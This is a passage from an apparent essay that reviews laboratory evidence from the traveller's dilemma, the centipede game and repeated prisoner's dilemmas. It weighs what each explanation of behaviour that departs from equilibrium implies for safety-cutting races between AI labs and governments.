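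The same people will claim high amounts when the bonus is small and low amounts when it is large. Holt describes a class of 20 students playing in ten teams of two. With a bonus of 10, their average claim was 137 in the first round and 146 in the tenth. One team began with the equilibrium claim of 80, found that its opponents had claimed 195, and raised its own claim in the next round. The team that earned the most claimed 177 on average. When the bonus then rose to 50, the class's claims fell to 80 within a few rounds.

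### Players with a single decision, and players who know the theory

Players who meet new partners over ten rounds can learn what people in their group tend to claim. Goeree and Holt prevented this in 2001 by having 50 students play the game once with a bonus of 5 cents and once with a bonus of 180, with other games in between. Claims could range from 180 to 300 cents. With the high bonus, close to 80 per cent of the students chose the equilibrium claim of 180, and the average claim was 201. With the low bonus, about the same share claimed the maximum of 300, and the average was 280.

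The students couldn't have been building a reputation or rewarding a partner for earlier restraint, since each version had only one round. They also didn't need practice to find the equilibrium when the bonus was high. That bonus was larger than the whole range of claims, so any two claims formed a prisoner's dilemma. With a bonus of 5, most pairs of claims formed a stag hunt.

People other than American students also make high claims when the bonus is low. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein gave the low-bonus version, in dollars, to about 2,500 people in seven countries who were going to attend one of his lectures. Scientific American reports that 55 per cent chose the maximum of 300 and fewer than one in seven chose 180, with similar results across countries. Rubinstein did not pay participants, so the survey is weaker evidence than the laboratory experiments. Those who claimed between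 295 and 299 took 96 seconds on average, compared with about 70 seconds for those who claimed 300, so the people who apparently thought hardest about undercutting lowered their claims by only a few dollars.

People may claim high amounts because they can't follow the argument for the minimum. Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005), in *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, tested this on members of the Game Theory Society, who are nearly all professional game theorists. The 51 entrants played Basu's original version, with claims from 2 to 100 and a bonus of 2. Each submitted one strategy to play against all the others and predicted what the others would do on average. One entrant, drawn at random, won 20 dollars times their average payoff. The winner had averaged 85 and received 1,700 dollars.

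Of the 45 entrants who submitted a single number, only three chose 2. Ten chose 100 and another 23 chose a number from 95 to 99. The entrants knew the argument for 2 as well as anyone does, but Becker and colleagues found that very few expected the others to act on it. Against a rival who claims 97, a claim of 96 earns 98 and a claim of 2 earns only 4, so high claims were sensible given what the others did.

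This result weakens a natural defence of race models, which is that the executives and officials in an AI race understand strategy better than students do. Understanding the logic of undercutting doesn't make people undercut all the way if they doubt that others will. But the game theorists played only with a tiny bonus. The students in Virginia did undercut when it paid well, and nothing in the game theorists' behaviour suggests that experts would hold back in that case.

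### Whose bonus matters

In all these experiments both players had the same bonus, so a player might claim less under a high bonus because undercutting pays more, because being undercut costs more, or because the rival has a stronger reason to undercut. Becchetti, Basu and Stanca (2011), in *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, gave each player a low or a high bonus independently of the other player's.

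The effect of raising both players' bonuses came entirely from the player's own bonus. Raising the rival's bonus lowered claims when the player's own bonus was low, but had no significant effect when it was high. Since a player's own bonus also sets that player's penalty, the experiment doesn't separate the temptation to undercut from the fear of being undercut. Fear probably played a part, because differences in risk aversion largely explained how players changed their claims.

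If developers behave the same way, a lab with a lot to gain from a lead will cut safety even if its rival has little to gain, so assurances about the rival's motives would do little to restrain it. A lab with little to gain would respond more to its rival's incentives, and might become less careful if it learned that the rival had a lot at stake.

### Gains, losses and experience

People may also be more willing to cooperate when trying to avoid losses. *Cooperating Over Losses and Competing Over Gains* (Ispano and Schwardmann, 2017) tested this with students in Toulouse. One group claimed between 3 and 8 euros. The other started with 11 euros and claimed between −8 and −3, so the same choices led to the same final earnings. The bonus was 3 euros for both groups.

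In the fifth round of the first experiment, the average claim was 3.51 euros in the group playing for gains and the equivalent of 4.96 euros, 41 per cent higher, in the group facing losses. But in a second experiment with ten rounds, both groups' claims approached the minimum, and the difference disappeared in the last two rounds. The difference also depended on the bonus. When Ispano and Schwardmann lowered it to 0.5 euros, both groups claimed more, and the group playing for gains cooperated slightly more than the group facing losses.

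Concern for the partner doesn't seem to explain the extra cooperation. In a separate task, students who divided a loss with someone else were not significantly more generous than students who divided a gain. But they took more risks and answered fewer quiz questions about the game correctly (4.2 of 8, compared with 5.9).

This only modestly supports the idea that fear of an AI disaster will make developers cooperate. Developers who think mainly about what they could lose might at first hold back more than those who think about the prize. But if that restraint came from risk-taking and mistakes, as it apparently did in Toulouse, it could fade as they gained experience or hired better analysts.

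### What the bonus corresponds to in a race

Basu suggests that the game helps explain how arms races lead to worse and worse outcomes through small steps. In an AI race, the bonus corresponds to what a developer gains over its rival by making a small cut in safety. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's example, first place is worth 100 and second place 20. Leaving aside the shared cost, a country that could turn an even race into a certain win would gain 40 and its rival would lose 40, so the bonus is half the difference between first and second place.

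In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, enmity (how much a team minds losing) has a similar role to the bonus in the traveller's dilemma. If two equally capable teams both choose a safety level of 0.8 and chance decides which wins, each team's expected payoff is 0.76 when enmity is 0.1. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount wins for certain and gets almost 0.8, a gain of about 5 per cent. When enmity is 1, the expected payoff is only 0.4, and the same cut almost doubles it. In the traveller's dilemma, undercutting a claim of 200 raises a player's payoff by 4.5 per cent with a bonus of 10 and by about 40 per cent with a bonus of 80.

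The model predicts that safety will fall to zero in both cases. The experiments suggest that this is far too pessimistic for teams that hardly mind losing, but not for teams that mind it very much. They also suggest that reducing enmity could improve safety. Cutting the bonus from 80 to 10 raised average claims from 81 to 186, whereas cutting enmity from 1 to 0.1 does not change the model's prediction for equally capable teams.

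A second experiment, published by Capra and other economists in 2002, is closer to competition between companies. As Holt explains, two sellers set prices for the same product, but only some buyers know which price is lower. The cheaper seller wins those buyers, and the other has to match its price to keep the rest. In equilibrium both sellers charge no more than their costs, however many buyers are informed. In the experiment, prices depended strongly on how much a seller gained by having the lower price.

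The gain from a small cut in safety would likewise be small if most customers stayed with their AI supplier when a rival released a better model a month earlier, or if the company in second place could still earn good profits. It would also be small if one lab were so far ahead that a minor delay couldn't change the order. It would be large if two labs were almost level and a brief lead let one of them use its AI to speed up its research until nobody could catch up. A developer's beliefs matter as much as the facts, because a lab that thinks a month's lead will decide everything is in effect playing with a large bonus, even if it is mistaken.

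### A single winner, a shared disaster and hidden choices

When the bonus is 5, a player who claims 200 and meets a claim of 199 still gets 194. In a race, though, the winner may take the whole prize, so a tiny difference in speed could decide who gets it. Such a race resembles the traveller's dilemma with a large bonus, where people make low claims, close to equilibrium. Those claims are a better guide to this kind of race than the high claims that critics usually have in mind when they cite the game against race models.

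Disaster is harder to fit into the analogy. The lower claim determines what both travellers get, much as the least careful developer may determine the danger for everyone. But the damage in the game is small and certain, since lowering the lower claim by 1 cent reduces each player's payment by 1 cent before the bonus. A small cut in safety might do no harm, or it might cause a disaster nobody recovers from. Players in the laboratory can also adjust their claims after a bad round, while developers might be unable to adjust after a disaster.

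Undercutting leaves a player worse off if the expected harm from even the smallest useful cut is larger than the bonus. In the experimental game, this would happen if players could claim only multiples of 10 and the bonus was 5. A player who answered a claim of 200 with 190 would get 195 instead of 200, so it would be an equilibrium for both to claim 200. AI labs may face similarly coarse choices, such as whether to run a three-month safety evaluation or skip it. If they ran it, that would be consistent with equilibrium reasoning, and a race model that included those choices and the risk of disaster could predict it.

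The two travellers also choose once and at the same time, whereas labs choose at different times and often can't see what their rivals have done about safety. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) found that the order of moves affects claims even when the second player can't see the first player's choice, although in theory it should make no difference. Players could claim between 4 and 8 units and got no feedback. Those who knew they were moving first claimed 5.57 on average, and 37 per cent chose the equilibrium claim. Those who knew they were moving second claimed 6.14 on average, and only 15 per cent chose it.

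Moving first seems to have made people reason more strategically. Capra and colleagues had considered that first movers might instead claim the maximum, acting as if the second player could see their choice. A lab that has to settle its safety plans secretly before its rival does might therefore undercut more than the simultaneous experiments suggest. But the order of moves had no such effect in a trust game that the same people played, so it may matter less where players' behaviour depends mainly on how much they care about each other.

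## The centipede game: when people keep cooperating near the end

In the centipede game, unlike the traveller's dilemma, players take turns and see every earlier move. Two AI labs might be in a similar position if each openly held back a new system for as long as the other did. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the game in 1981, and Ken Binmore later named it after its diagram, which has a long body and many legs. In *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game*, Pulford, Krockow and colleagues (2016) compare the game to two software developers taking turns improving a program. Each contribution makes the program more valuable, but either developer can sell it at any point.

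### Why the game should end at once

The table shows a version that several experimenters have used, with payoffs in dollars. At each move, one player either stops the game or passes the turn to the other. Each pass doubles the two players' combined payoff.

| Move | Whose turn | A's payoff if the game stops here | B's payoff if the game stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 8 |
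| 3 | A | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | B | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | A | 64 | 16 |
| 6 | B | 32 | 128 |
| Nobody stops | – | 256 | 64 |

Backward induction starts at move 6, where B gets 128 by stopping and 64 by passing. If B cares only about money, B stops. At move 5, A foresees this and compares 64 from stopping with the 32 A would get if B stops at move 6, so A stops. At move 4, B compares 32 with 16 and also stops. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so A stops at move 1, and A gets 4 dollars and B gets 1. If both had always passed, A would have got 256 and B 64.

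This argument requires both players to be rational, and it also requires A to be sure that B will stop at move 2. For that, A must be sure that B is sure that A would stop at move 3, and so on. Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2017), in *Reasons for cooperating in repeated interactions*, count seven layers of such knowledge in an eight-move game.

Passing can be worthwhile even if the other player will probably stop. At move 1, A can stop and take 4. If A passes, A gets 2 when B stops but at least 16 when B passes too, because A can then stop at move 3. Passing is therefore the better bet if A thinks there is more than a one in seven chance (14 per cent) that B will pass. This threshold is the same at every move except the last.

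Other versions require more trust. In the eight-move game that Pulford, Colman and Lawrence describe, if A stops at once, A gets 8 and B gets 6. Each pass takes 2 from the player who makes it and gives the other player 5. If A passes, A gets 6 if B then stops, or 11 if B passes and A stops on the next move. Passing therefore raises A's expected payoff above 8 only if the chance that B will pass is above 40 per cent.

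### How long people wait

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, were the first to test the prediction in the laboratory. According to *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012), a review of research on group decisions, 37 of their 662 games (5.6 per cent) ended at the first move and 23 (3.5 per cent) continued to the end without anyone stopping. In the other 91 per cent, the first player passed and someone stopped later. Only 0.7 per cent of six-move games ended at the first move, so nearly all of the 37 were shorter games.

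Somebody took the larger share in 96.5 per cent of the games, although these results are often cited as evidence of cooperation. Backward induction fails badly at predicting when the game ends. But if one developer breaking away is enough to start an AI race, a model that predicts an immediate race would usually be right that a race happens, even though it would be wrong about when it starts.

People also pass when passing can't increase the total payoff. In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, each pass changed only how a fixed sum would be divided, and the equilibrium was also the outcome that theories of fairness predict. Players still often failed to choose it. A wish to make both players richer therefore can't explain all the passing, and noise and mistakes are obvious possible explanations for the rest.

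Krockow, Colman and Pulford's (2016) systematic review of experiments found that people cooperate frequently except under certain extreme conditions. Payoffs were among the strongest influences, especially how much the players jointly gain from a pass and how much the passing player risks. These two amounts determine how much trust a pass requires, which was 14 and 40 per cent in the examples above. Cooperation also depended on the number of players, whether the game was repeated, whether individuals or groups made the decisions, and players' attitudes to each other's earnings.

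The effect of repeated play depends on whether people keep the same partner. Pulford, Colman and Lawrence summarise earlier experiments as showing that cooperation falls only slightly or not at all as people play more games. When they kept the same two people together for several games, reciprocity increased cooperation from one game to the next, though they found no sign of reciprocity within a single game. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), in which players met new partners over ten rounds, found somewhat faster movement towards the equilibrium.

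The way an experimenter presents the game can change players' attitudes to each other. Pulford, Krockow and colleagues encouraged some players to compete and others to think only of their own earnings, and gave a third group no encouragement either way. The third group played much like the players encouraged to compete, and less cooperatively than we would expect of people simply interested in money.

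A competitive player needs much more trust to cooperate. If A cares only about finishing as far ahead of B as possible, stopping at move 1 is worth 4 − 1 = 3. Passing is worth 2 − 8 = −6 if B stops and 16 − 4 = 12 if B passes and A then stops. A should therefore pass only if B is more than 50 per cent likely to pass, compared with 14 per cent if A cares only about money. Governments that see AI as a contest for supremacy may therefore need far more assurance about each other than companies that mainly want to make a profit.

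### Two experiments with chess players

Chess players are used to working backwards from the end of a game, so one might expect them to stop immediately. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked players play the game at tournaments and found that 69 per cent stopped immediately. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a statistics tutorial, reproduces the data, which cover 211 games at tournaments in Benasque, León and Sestao. All 26 grandmasters who moved first stopped at once, as did 76 per cent of the international masters, the next highest title. Among students who played a single game, 7.5 per cent stopped at once.

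Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, repeated the tournament experiment in the United States with the same payoffs and got almost the opposite result. Of their 102 games, 4 ended at the first move, 10 at the second, 17 at the third, 25 at the fourth, 27 at the fifth and 12 at the sixth. Nobody stopped in the other 7. None of the 16 grandmasters who moved first stopped at the first move. Players who passed at the first move earned 44.85 dollars on average, compared with 4 dollars for those who stopped.

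Levitt and colleagues also tested directly whether their players could reason backwards. In the "race to 100", two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins 10 dollars. A player who brings the total to 90 can guarantee a win, and reasoning backwards shows that the same is true of 80, 70 and so on down to 10. Since the loser gets nothing, kindness and trust have no role. In 57 per cent of the pairs, one player reached 10 and made no mistake after that. When players could add any number from 1 to 10 instead, the winning totals were 1, 12, 23 and so on, and only 13 per cent of the pairs solved the game on the first move.

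Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. They passed all ten times they could have stopped the centipede game at the first move. Over the whole game, they passed about as often as the players who had shown no skill at backward induction. Understanding the argument for stopping early evidently didn't make people follow it. Similarly, most of the professional game theorists in Becker and colleagues' experiment did not make the lowest claim in the traveller's dilemma.

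The two tournament experiments were similar, so it is hard to say why their results differ so much. Players in both knew that they would play the centipede game only once. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew that they were facing another chess player, and Levitt and colleagues' players probably assumed it, though they were not told. Each pair in the American experiment also played the two number games, but this can't explain the difference, because only 1.9 per cent of the pairs who played the centipede game first, without knowing what would follow, stopped at once.

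Levitt and colleagues suggest that cooperation may be a habit on the tournament circuit, where players sometimes agree on a draw in advance or arrange to share prize money. One grandmaster whose game reached the final move said he would have stopped if his opponent had been an enemy who would use the money to hurt him, but he considered the man a friend. His choice depended on how he saw his opponent, which the payoffs in the diagram don't include.

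Palacios-Huerta and Volij also ran a laboratory experiment with ten repetitions, which Levitt and colleagues did not try to repeat. According to an earlier version of *Field Centipedes*, chess players who met each other moved quickly to the equilibrium, while students who met each other did not. When students met chess players, immediate stopping was ten times as common as when students met each other. The students' behaviour must have changed because of what they expected of their opponents or what they learned from playing against them. This is the mechanism behind the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear. A lab that would wait for a competitor it trusts may race against one it regards as a ruthless strategist.

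### When groups decide

AI labs and states make their important decisions in boards, committees and cabinets. Bornstein, Kugler and Ziegelmeyer (2004) compared centipede games between two individuals with games between two groups of three. Neither individuals nor groups fully followed backward induction, but the groups stopped significantly earlier. Kugler and colleagues report that in a version where the total payoff stayed constant, groups were less altruistic and made fewer reasoning errors than individuals.

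Groups also defected more often than individuals in nearly all the prisoner's dilemma experiments by the psychologists Chester Insko and John Schopler and their colleagues. The review discusses three reasons. Members can encourage each other to put the group's interests first, they expect other groups to be greedy, and no single member has to answer for the decision. In another experiment in the review, a single member who wanted to defect persuaded the rest of the group in more than half of the cases.

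Talking to the other side helps groups less than it helps individuals, because groups tend not to believe what other groups say. This is a bad sign for informal understandings between AI labs. Results from individual players probably overstate how long organisations would keep cooperating, so the experimental evidence against race models is weaker for companies and governments than for individuals.

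It is unclear how far this applies to a real company. Members of an experimental group all earn the same amount, so none has a reason to resist a profitable defection. An AI company may employ safety staff who object to a hasty release, and its directors may be personally liable for the consequences. Anonymity also seems to matter. In an experiment on sharing money, pairs who were easy to identify gave more than individuals did, while in a more anonymous experiment groups of three gave less. Groups can also be better than individuals at reaching good outcomes together, as teams were in a set of games where players mainly needed to coordinate.

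### Prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round

A player can end the centipede game with a single move. When two labs choose between safety and speed for each new generation of products, however, the game continues after each choice, and each lab can respond to what the other did last time. If both know which generation will be the last, they are playing a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, and backward induction predicts that they will race from the start.

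Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reanalysed data from five earlier experiments with 340 participants. People cooperated more when a match (the series of rounds with one partner) was longer and when defecting brought a smaller gain. As people played more matches, average cooperation rose if matches lasted more than eight rounds and fell if they lasted fewer.

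One reason to cooperate more in longer matches is that there is more to gain. Embrey and colleagues compare defecting in every round with cooperating until somebody defects. They calculate the minimum probability a player must assign to the partner using the second strategy for it to be worth using too. This probability is *ℓ*/((*H* − 1) + *ℓ* − *g*), where *H* is the number of rounds, *g* is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and *ℓ* is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both *g* and *ℓ* are divided by the difference in payoff between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

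In the safety game with payoffs of 3 for mutual safety, 4 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for safety alone, *g* is 1 and *ℓ* is 2, so the required confidence is 2/*H*. Over four rounds, a lab should start safely only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will too, but over ten rounds 20 per cent is enough. The calculation leaves out strategies such as cooperating until the last round and then defecting.

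Embrey and colleagues then ran an experiment with students at New York University, who played up to 30 matches, each with a new partner. Matches lasted four or eight rounds, and the payoffs made defection either mildly or strongly tempting. Cooperating in the long matches with a strong temptation required the same confidence in one's partner as cooperating in the short matches with a mild one. First-round cooperation was much the same in these two kinds of match, mostly between 40 and 60 per cent. It should have been higher in the long matches if people cooperate in them because they can't reason back through many rounds.

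First-round cooperation was nearly 90 per cent when matches were long and the temptation to defect was mild, but about 20 per cent when matches were short and the temptation was strong. Backward induction predicts zero cooperation in all four combinations of match length and temptation, so the size of its error varies widely, as it did for the equilibrium prediction in the traveller's dilemma.

Cooperation nevertheless unravelled from the end. With practice, most players learned to cooperate up to a certain round and defect from then on. The best reply to a partner who will defect from round six is to defect from round five, so players who expect this start defecting earlier. Leaving aside first-round failures, the most common round for cooperation to break down in the long matches with a mild temptation moved one round earlier with every ten matches played. Meanwhile, more pairs started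 cooperating. Experience therefore increased cooperation in the early rounds and reduced it in the late ones, which explains why earlier experimenters had disagreed about its effect.

Embrey and colleagues estimated how each student learned, then simulated many more matches. With long matches and a mild temptation, some cooperation survived even after 1,000 matches, although only in the early rounds, and it was slowly declining. In the other three conditions, it soon fell below 10 per cent. When they gave the simulated students from the most cooperative condition the payoffs with the strong temptation, cooperation fell below 10 per cent in fewer than 50 matches. The difference between the conditions was mainly due to the payoffs rather than to differences between the students.

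An AI lab won't run 30 races with a new rival each time, so the slow unravelling of cooperation across matches may matter less than how players behave in the first few matches. In their first match, fewer than half of the players in long matches followed a consistent plan of cooperating up to some round, and many switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. Players in an experiment can recover from an early defection, but two AI labs might not be able to if the defection has given one of them a decisive lead.

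Cooperation in the last round became rare in all four conditions, especially after the first ten matches, so the average overstates how much restraint to expect at the end of a match. If AI systems grow more capable with each generation, the last generation before one side wins is also the most dangerous, and the experiments give the least reason to expect restraint there. Real labs may not know which generation will be the last, which in theory makes cooperation easier to sustain. But that uncertainty disappears if a lab becomes convinced that the next system will decide the race.

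### Is an AI race a centipede game?

A race resembles a centipede game if waiting increases what both sides can win and either side can end the wait by moving first. For example, two labs might each hold back a powerful system while safety research advances. Both know that a safer system would be worth more to each of them, but also that the first to release one would gain an advantage. A lab passes by waiting a little longer and stops by releasing its system.

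The experiments count most directly against the informal argument that it is better to break a pause now because somebody will eventually break it anyway. They count less directly against formal race models such as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's, Fudenberg and Koh's, or Han and colleagues', because developers in those models don't work back from a known last move.

A centipede player who stops gets the larger share immediately and for certain, while a developer who breaks away may fail or cause a disaster. Whether this risk makes waiting more attractive depends on who bears it.

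Suppose we add a shared risk to the payoffs in the table, so that stopping at any move leads with probability *q* to a disaster that leaves both players with nothing, while waiting until the end is safe. If B is going to stop at move 6, A expects 64(1 − *q*) from stopping at move 5 and 32(1 − *q*) from passing. The risk reduces both amounts by the same proportion, so A still prefers to stop. At move 6, however, B compares 128(1 − *q*) from stopping with a certain 64 from passing, and passes if *q* is above 50 per cent. If A knows this, A passes at move 5 as well, and backward induction, which ended the original game at the first move, now leads both players to wait until the end.

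The threshold is lower if a disaster is worse than getting nothing. If a disaster cost B 1,152 dollars, for instance, B would wait at move 6 whenever the risk was above 5 per cent. But if A thinks that B underestimates the risk and will stop at move 6, A still does better by stopping at move 5.

Trust matters less when the risk is private. At move 5, A gets 64(1 − *q*) by stopping and at least 32 by passing, since B's failure wouldn't affect A. A therefore passes whenever *q* is above 50 per cent, even if B is certain to stop next. Similarly, a developer who fears an accident that would ruin only itself may do better to let a rival go first.

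Waiting can also make sense without trust if safety improves quickly. Suppose a disaster leaves both players with nothing, and the chance of avoiding one is 40 per cent at move 5 but 90 per cent at move 6. A then expects 64 × 0.4 = 25.6 from stopping at move 5 and 32 × 0.9 = 28.8 from letting B stop at move 6. With these payoffs, A prefers to wait whenever one more move more than doubles the chance of avoiding disaster. Safety research that raises that chance by only a few percentage points per move would not be enough.

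The experiments may reward waiting more than a real race would. In the table the total doubles with every pass, and the player who doesn't stop still gets a fifth of it. In a race where the loser gets nothing and the total grows by 10 per cent with each pass, a player could stop with 5 now or hope to stop with 6.05 two moves later. Passing would be the better choice only if the chance that the rival will pass too were above 83 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in the original game. Most people would find passing unattractive on those terms, even without using backward induction.

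Centipede players also know whether the other has passed, whereas a lab that promises to wait may keep working in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this problem can make pacing collapse. Stopping ends the centipede game, but a developer who is seen breaking away may still face a response from its rival.

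## Why people depart from equilibrium, and what each explanation implies for a race

People undercut much less than equilibrium predicts when the bonus in the traveller's dilemma is small, and they keep passing in the centipede game even though backward induction implies they should stop. Whether AI developers would hold back in the same way depends on why people do so in these games. Players may make mistakes, reason only a few steps ahead, care about the other player or be unsure what kind of player they face. These explanations often predict the same behaviour in the laboratory but different behaviour in a race.

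### Noisy choice

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed an equilibrium for players who make mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often than worse ones, and they expect the same of each other. The most common version uses the logit formula, which gives the probability of racing as 1/(1 + e^(−*λx*)). Here *x* is the payoff from racing minus the payoff from safety, and *λ*, the precision, measures how strongly players respond to that difference. At a precision of 0, they choose at random. As the precision rises, they come closer to always choosing the better option, and their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium.

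Suppose the precision is 1. If the payoff from racing is one unit higher than the payoff from safety, a player races 73 per cent of the time instead of always. If it is one unit lower, the player races 27 per cent of the time instead of never. Noise therefore reduces racing where theory predicts it and increases it where theory predicts safety.

In equilibrium, *x* depends on the other player's mistakes. In the safety game from the beginning (3 for mutual safety, 4 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing, 0 for safety alone), each lab races 87 per cent of the time at a precision of 1. In the stag hunt version, where racing alone pays 2.5, the only quantal response equilibrium at the same precision has each lab racing 83 per cent of the time, because a lab that expects mistakes from its rival finds safety too risky. The stag hunt has a mostly safe equilibrium only when the precision reaches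 about 8.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey show in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (2018) that, under the usual assumptions, players choose a dominated option less than half the time. Noise can therefore explain some cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but not cooperation by a majority. In one experiment they discuss, players met a new partner in each round, and 20 to 25 per cent cooperated in the later rounds. For those payoffs, the formula gives a cooperation rate of 22 per cent at a precision of 0.4.

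Mistakes can also reinforce each other. In the pricing experiment described earlier, where the cheaper of two sellers sells more, the equilibrium price was 60 and the highest allowed price was 160. When the more expensive seller still sold 80 per cent as much as the cheaper one, the average price was 121, above the midpoint of 110 that random choice would produce. If one seller may set a high price by mistake, the other loses less by raising its own price, which encourages the first to raise its price further. Using a precision estimated from the 1999 traveller's dilemma experiment, Goeree and colleagues calculate an average of 128 for this version. When the more expensive seller sold only 20 per cent as much, they calculate 78, and the actual average was just under 70. Noise therefore accounts well for how people respond to the gain from undercutting.

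The implications of noise are less clear when the stakes are very high. In the logit formula, doubling all the payoffs has the same effect as doubling the precision. If the payoff from racing exceeds the payoff from safety by 10 units instead of 1, a player with a precision of 1 races more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Developers who believe the winner of an AI race will gain an enormous prize would then almost never choose safety by mistake.

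Behaviour in the centipede game doesn't fit this well, because a quarter of players who reached the last move of the four-move version passed, although the stakes were highest there. Goeree and colleagues therefore use another formula, in which choices depend on the ratio between payoffs, so doubling every payoff doesn't change the predicted choices. It gives a stopping rate of 69 per cent at the last move, close to the actual 75 per cent, but only 37 per cent at the third move, where the actual rate was 64 per cent. When experimenters raised the possible payoffs to thousands of dollars, players stopped earlier, but most still passed at the first move. Higher stakes seem to reduce this kind of departure from equilibrium without removing it.

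Mistakes matter more if a single racer can endanger everyone. Suppose five developers would each gain one unit by choosing safety, and their precision is 1. Each races 27 per cent of the time, so if their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one races is 79 per cent. Goeree and colleagues describe the volunteer's dilemma, in which one person's action helps the whole group instead of endangering it. In theory, larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer. In an experiment with groups of 3 to 12, larger groups failed less often, as one would expect if each member sometimes volunteers by mistake.

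Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without limits on the form of the mistakes, the theory can fit any behaviour in any single game. Goeree and colleagues reply that it makes testable predictions under the assumption used in nearly all applications, that errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option.

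Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) tested quantal response equilibrium in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, using a series of matching pennies games, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. They strongly rejected the logit formula. They rejected quantal response behaviour for 70 per cent of participants under the conventional assumptions, but for only 30 per cent when they let attitudes to money and patterns of error vary freely. Participants also chose the option at the top of the screen too often. The 73 and 27 per cent above therefore illustrate the direction of the effect, not its likely size in a real race.

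### A few steps of reasoning

Level-k reasoning explains departures from equilibrium by what players believe about each other. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) reviews the evidence. A level-0 player, who may exist only in other players' minds, usually chooses at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. Most people reason at levels 1 to 3.

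The clearest evidence comes from guessing games. In one, more than 7,500 newspaper and magazine readers each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won. In equilibrium everyone chooses 0. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and chooses 33, a level-2 player expects 33 and chooses 22, and a level-3 player expects 22 and chooses 15. The readers' guesses clustered around such numbers, and Crawford and colleagues argue that no reasonable pattern of random error would produce those clusters.

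In the traveller's dilemma with claims from 80 to 200 cents, a level-1 player who expects a random claim does best by claiming 200 minus twice the bonus, or 80 if that falls below the minimum. The best claim is therefore 190 with a bonus of 5 and 80 with a bonus of 80. Each further level lowers the claim by only 1 cent until it reaches 80. In the first round of the Virginia experiment, claims averaged about 180 with the low bonus and 120 with the high one. Level-k reasoning thus correctly predicts that a higher bonus lowers claims, but it overstates how far people undercut at first when the bonus is high.

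In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, two equally capable teams choose zero safety in equilibrium, whether their enmity is 1 or 0.1. A level-1 team expects its rival to choose a random safety level between 0 and 1, so its best reply is a safety level of 1/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the enmity. This is 0.5 with an enmity of 1 and 0.91 with an enmity of 0.1. Higher-level teams choose only slightly less safety. If developers reason like this, the model greatly overstates racing, although an enmity of 1 still leaves about a 50 per cent risk of disaster.

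But this explanation gives no reason to expect less racing in a prisoner's dilemma. Players at level 1 and above never choose a dominated option, except by mistake, so they all race. They also race in the stag hunt above. Against a rival who chooses at random, safety earns 1.5 on average and racing earns 2.25, so a level-1 lab races, and every higher level races in reply. If the payoffs made safety the better reply to a random rival, every lab at level 1 and above would choose safety.

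In the six-move centipede game, players at levels one to three all pass until at least the fourth move. Crawford and colleagues suspect that people stop at a low level mainly because they believe others will not go higher, rather than because they are incapable of thinking further, although they consider the evidence inconclusive. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford recorded participants' choices in 16 games and which payoff information they looked up. Most participants understood the games and tried to maximise their earnings, but many had simplified models of what others would do.

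This restraint is fragile, because a lab that learns how carefully its rival has analysed the race may reason further itself. Players also tend to move towards equilibrium as they repeat a game. But the race to build the first transformative AI has no close precedent, and level-k reasoning describes people best when they first play an unfamiliar game.

### Concern for others

People may also hold back because they care what happens to the other player. Suppose a lab values its own payoff plus a fraction *w* of its rival's. In the safety game, mutual safety is then worth 3 + 3*w* to it, while racing alone is worth 4. If *w* is above one-third, the lab prefers safety when its rival is safe. It still prefers racing when its rival races, unless it values its rival's payoff more than its own. Moderate concern on both sides turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the labs still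 have to trust each other.

Ill will has the opposite effect. In the stag hunt where racing alone pays 2.5, putting a weight below −1/6 on the rival's payoff makes racing dominant. So a government that wants to stay ahead as well as prosper may be in a prisoner's dilemma even if the material payoffs alone describe a stag hunt.

Concern for the other player can explain cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma between strangers, but it explains cooperation in the traveller's dilemma less well. When both players claim 200 cents and the bonus is 5 cents, a player who undercuts by 1 cent gains 4 cents and costs the other 6. A player who held back purely out of kindness would have to value the other's money at least two-thirds as much as their own.

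An AI lab is unlikely to feel much concern for a competitor, but it may care about the public. Suppose that racing alone adds one percentage point to the risk of a disaster in which outsiders would lose 1,000. The expected harm to them is 10, so a lab that gives their losses a tenth of the weight of its own counts this as a loss of 1, which equals its gain from racing alone. If a rival is already racing and creating the whole risk, the lab's choice doesn't change the expected harm, so concern for the public gives it no reason to hold back. The shared loss cancels out in the same way in Tan's model.

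### Reputation when the rival may be a cooperator

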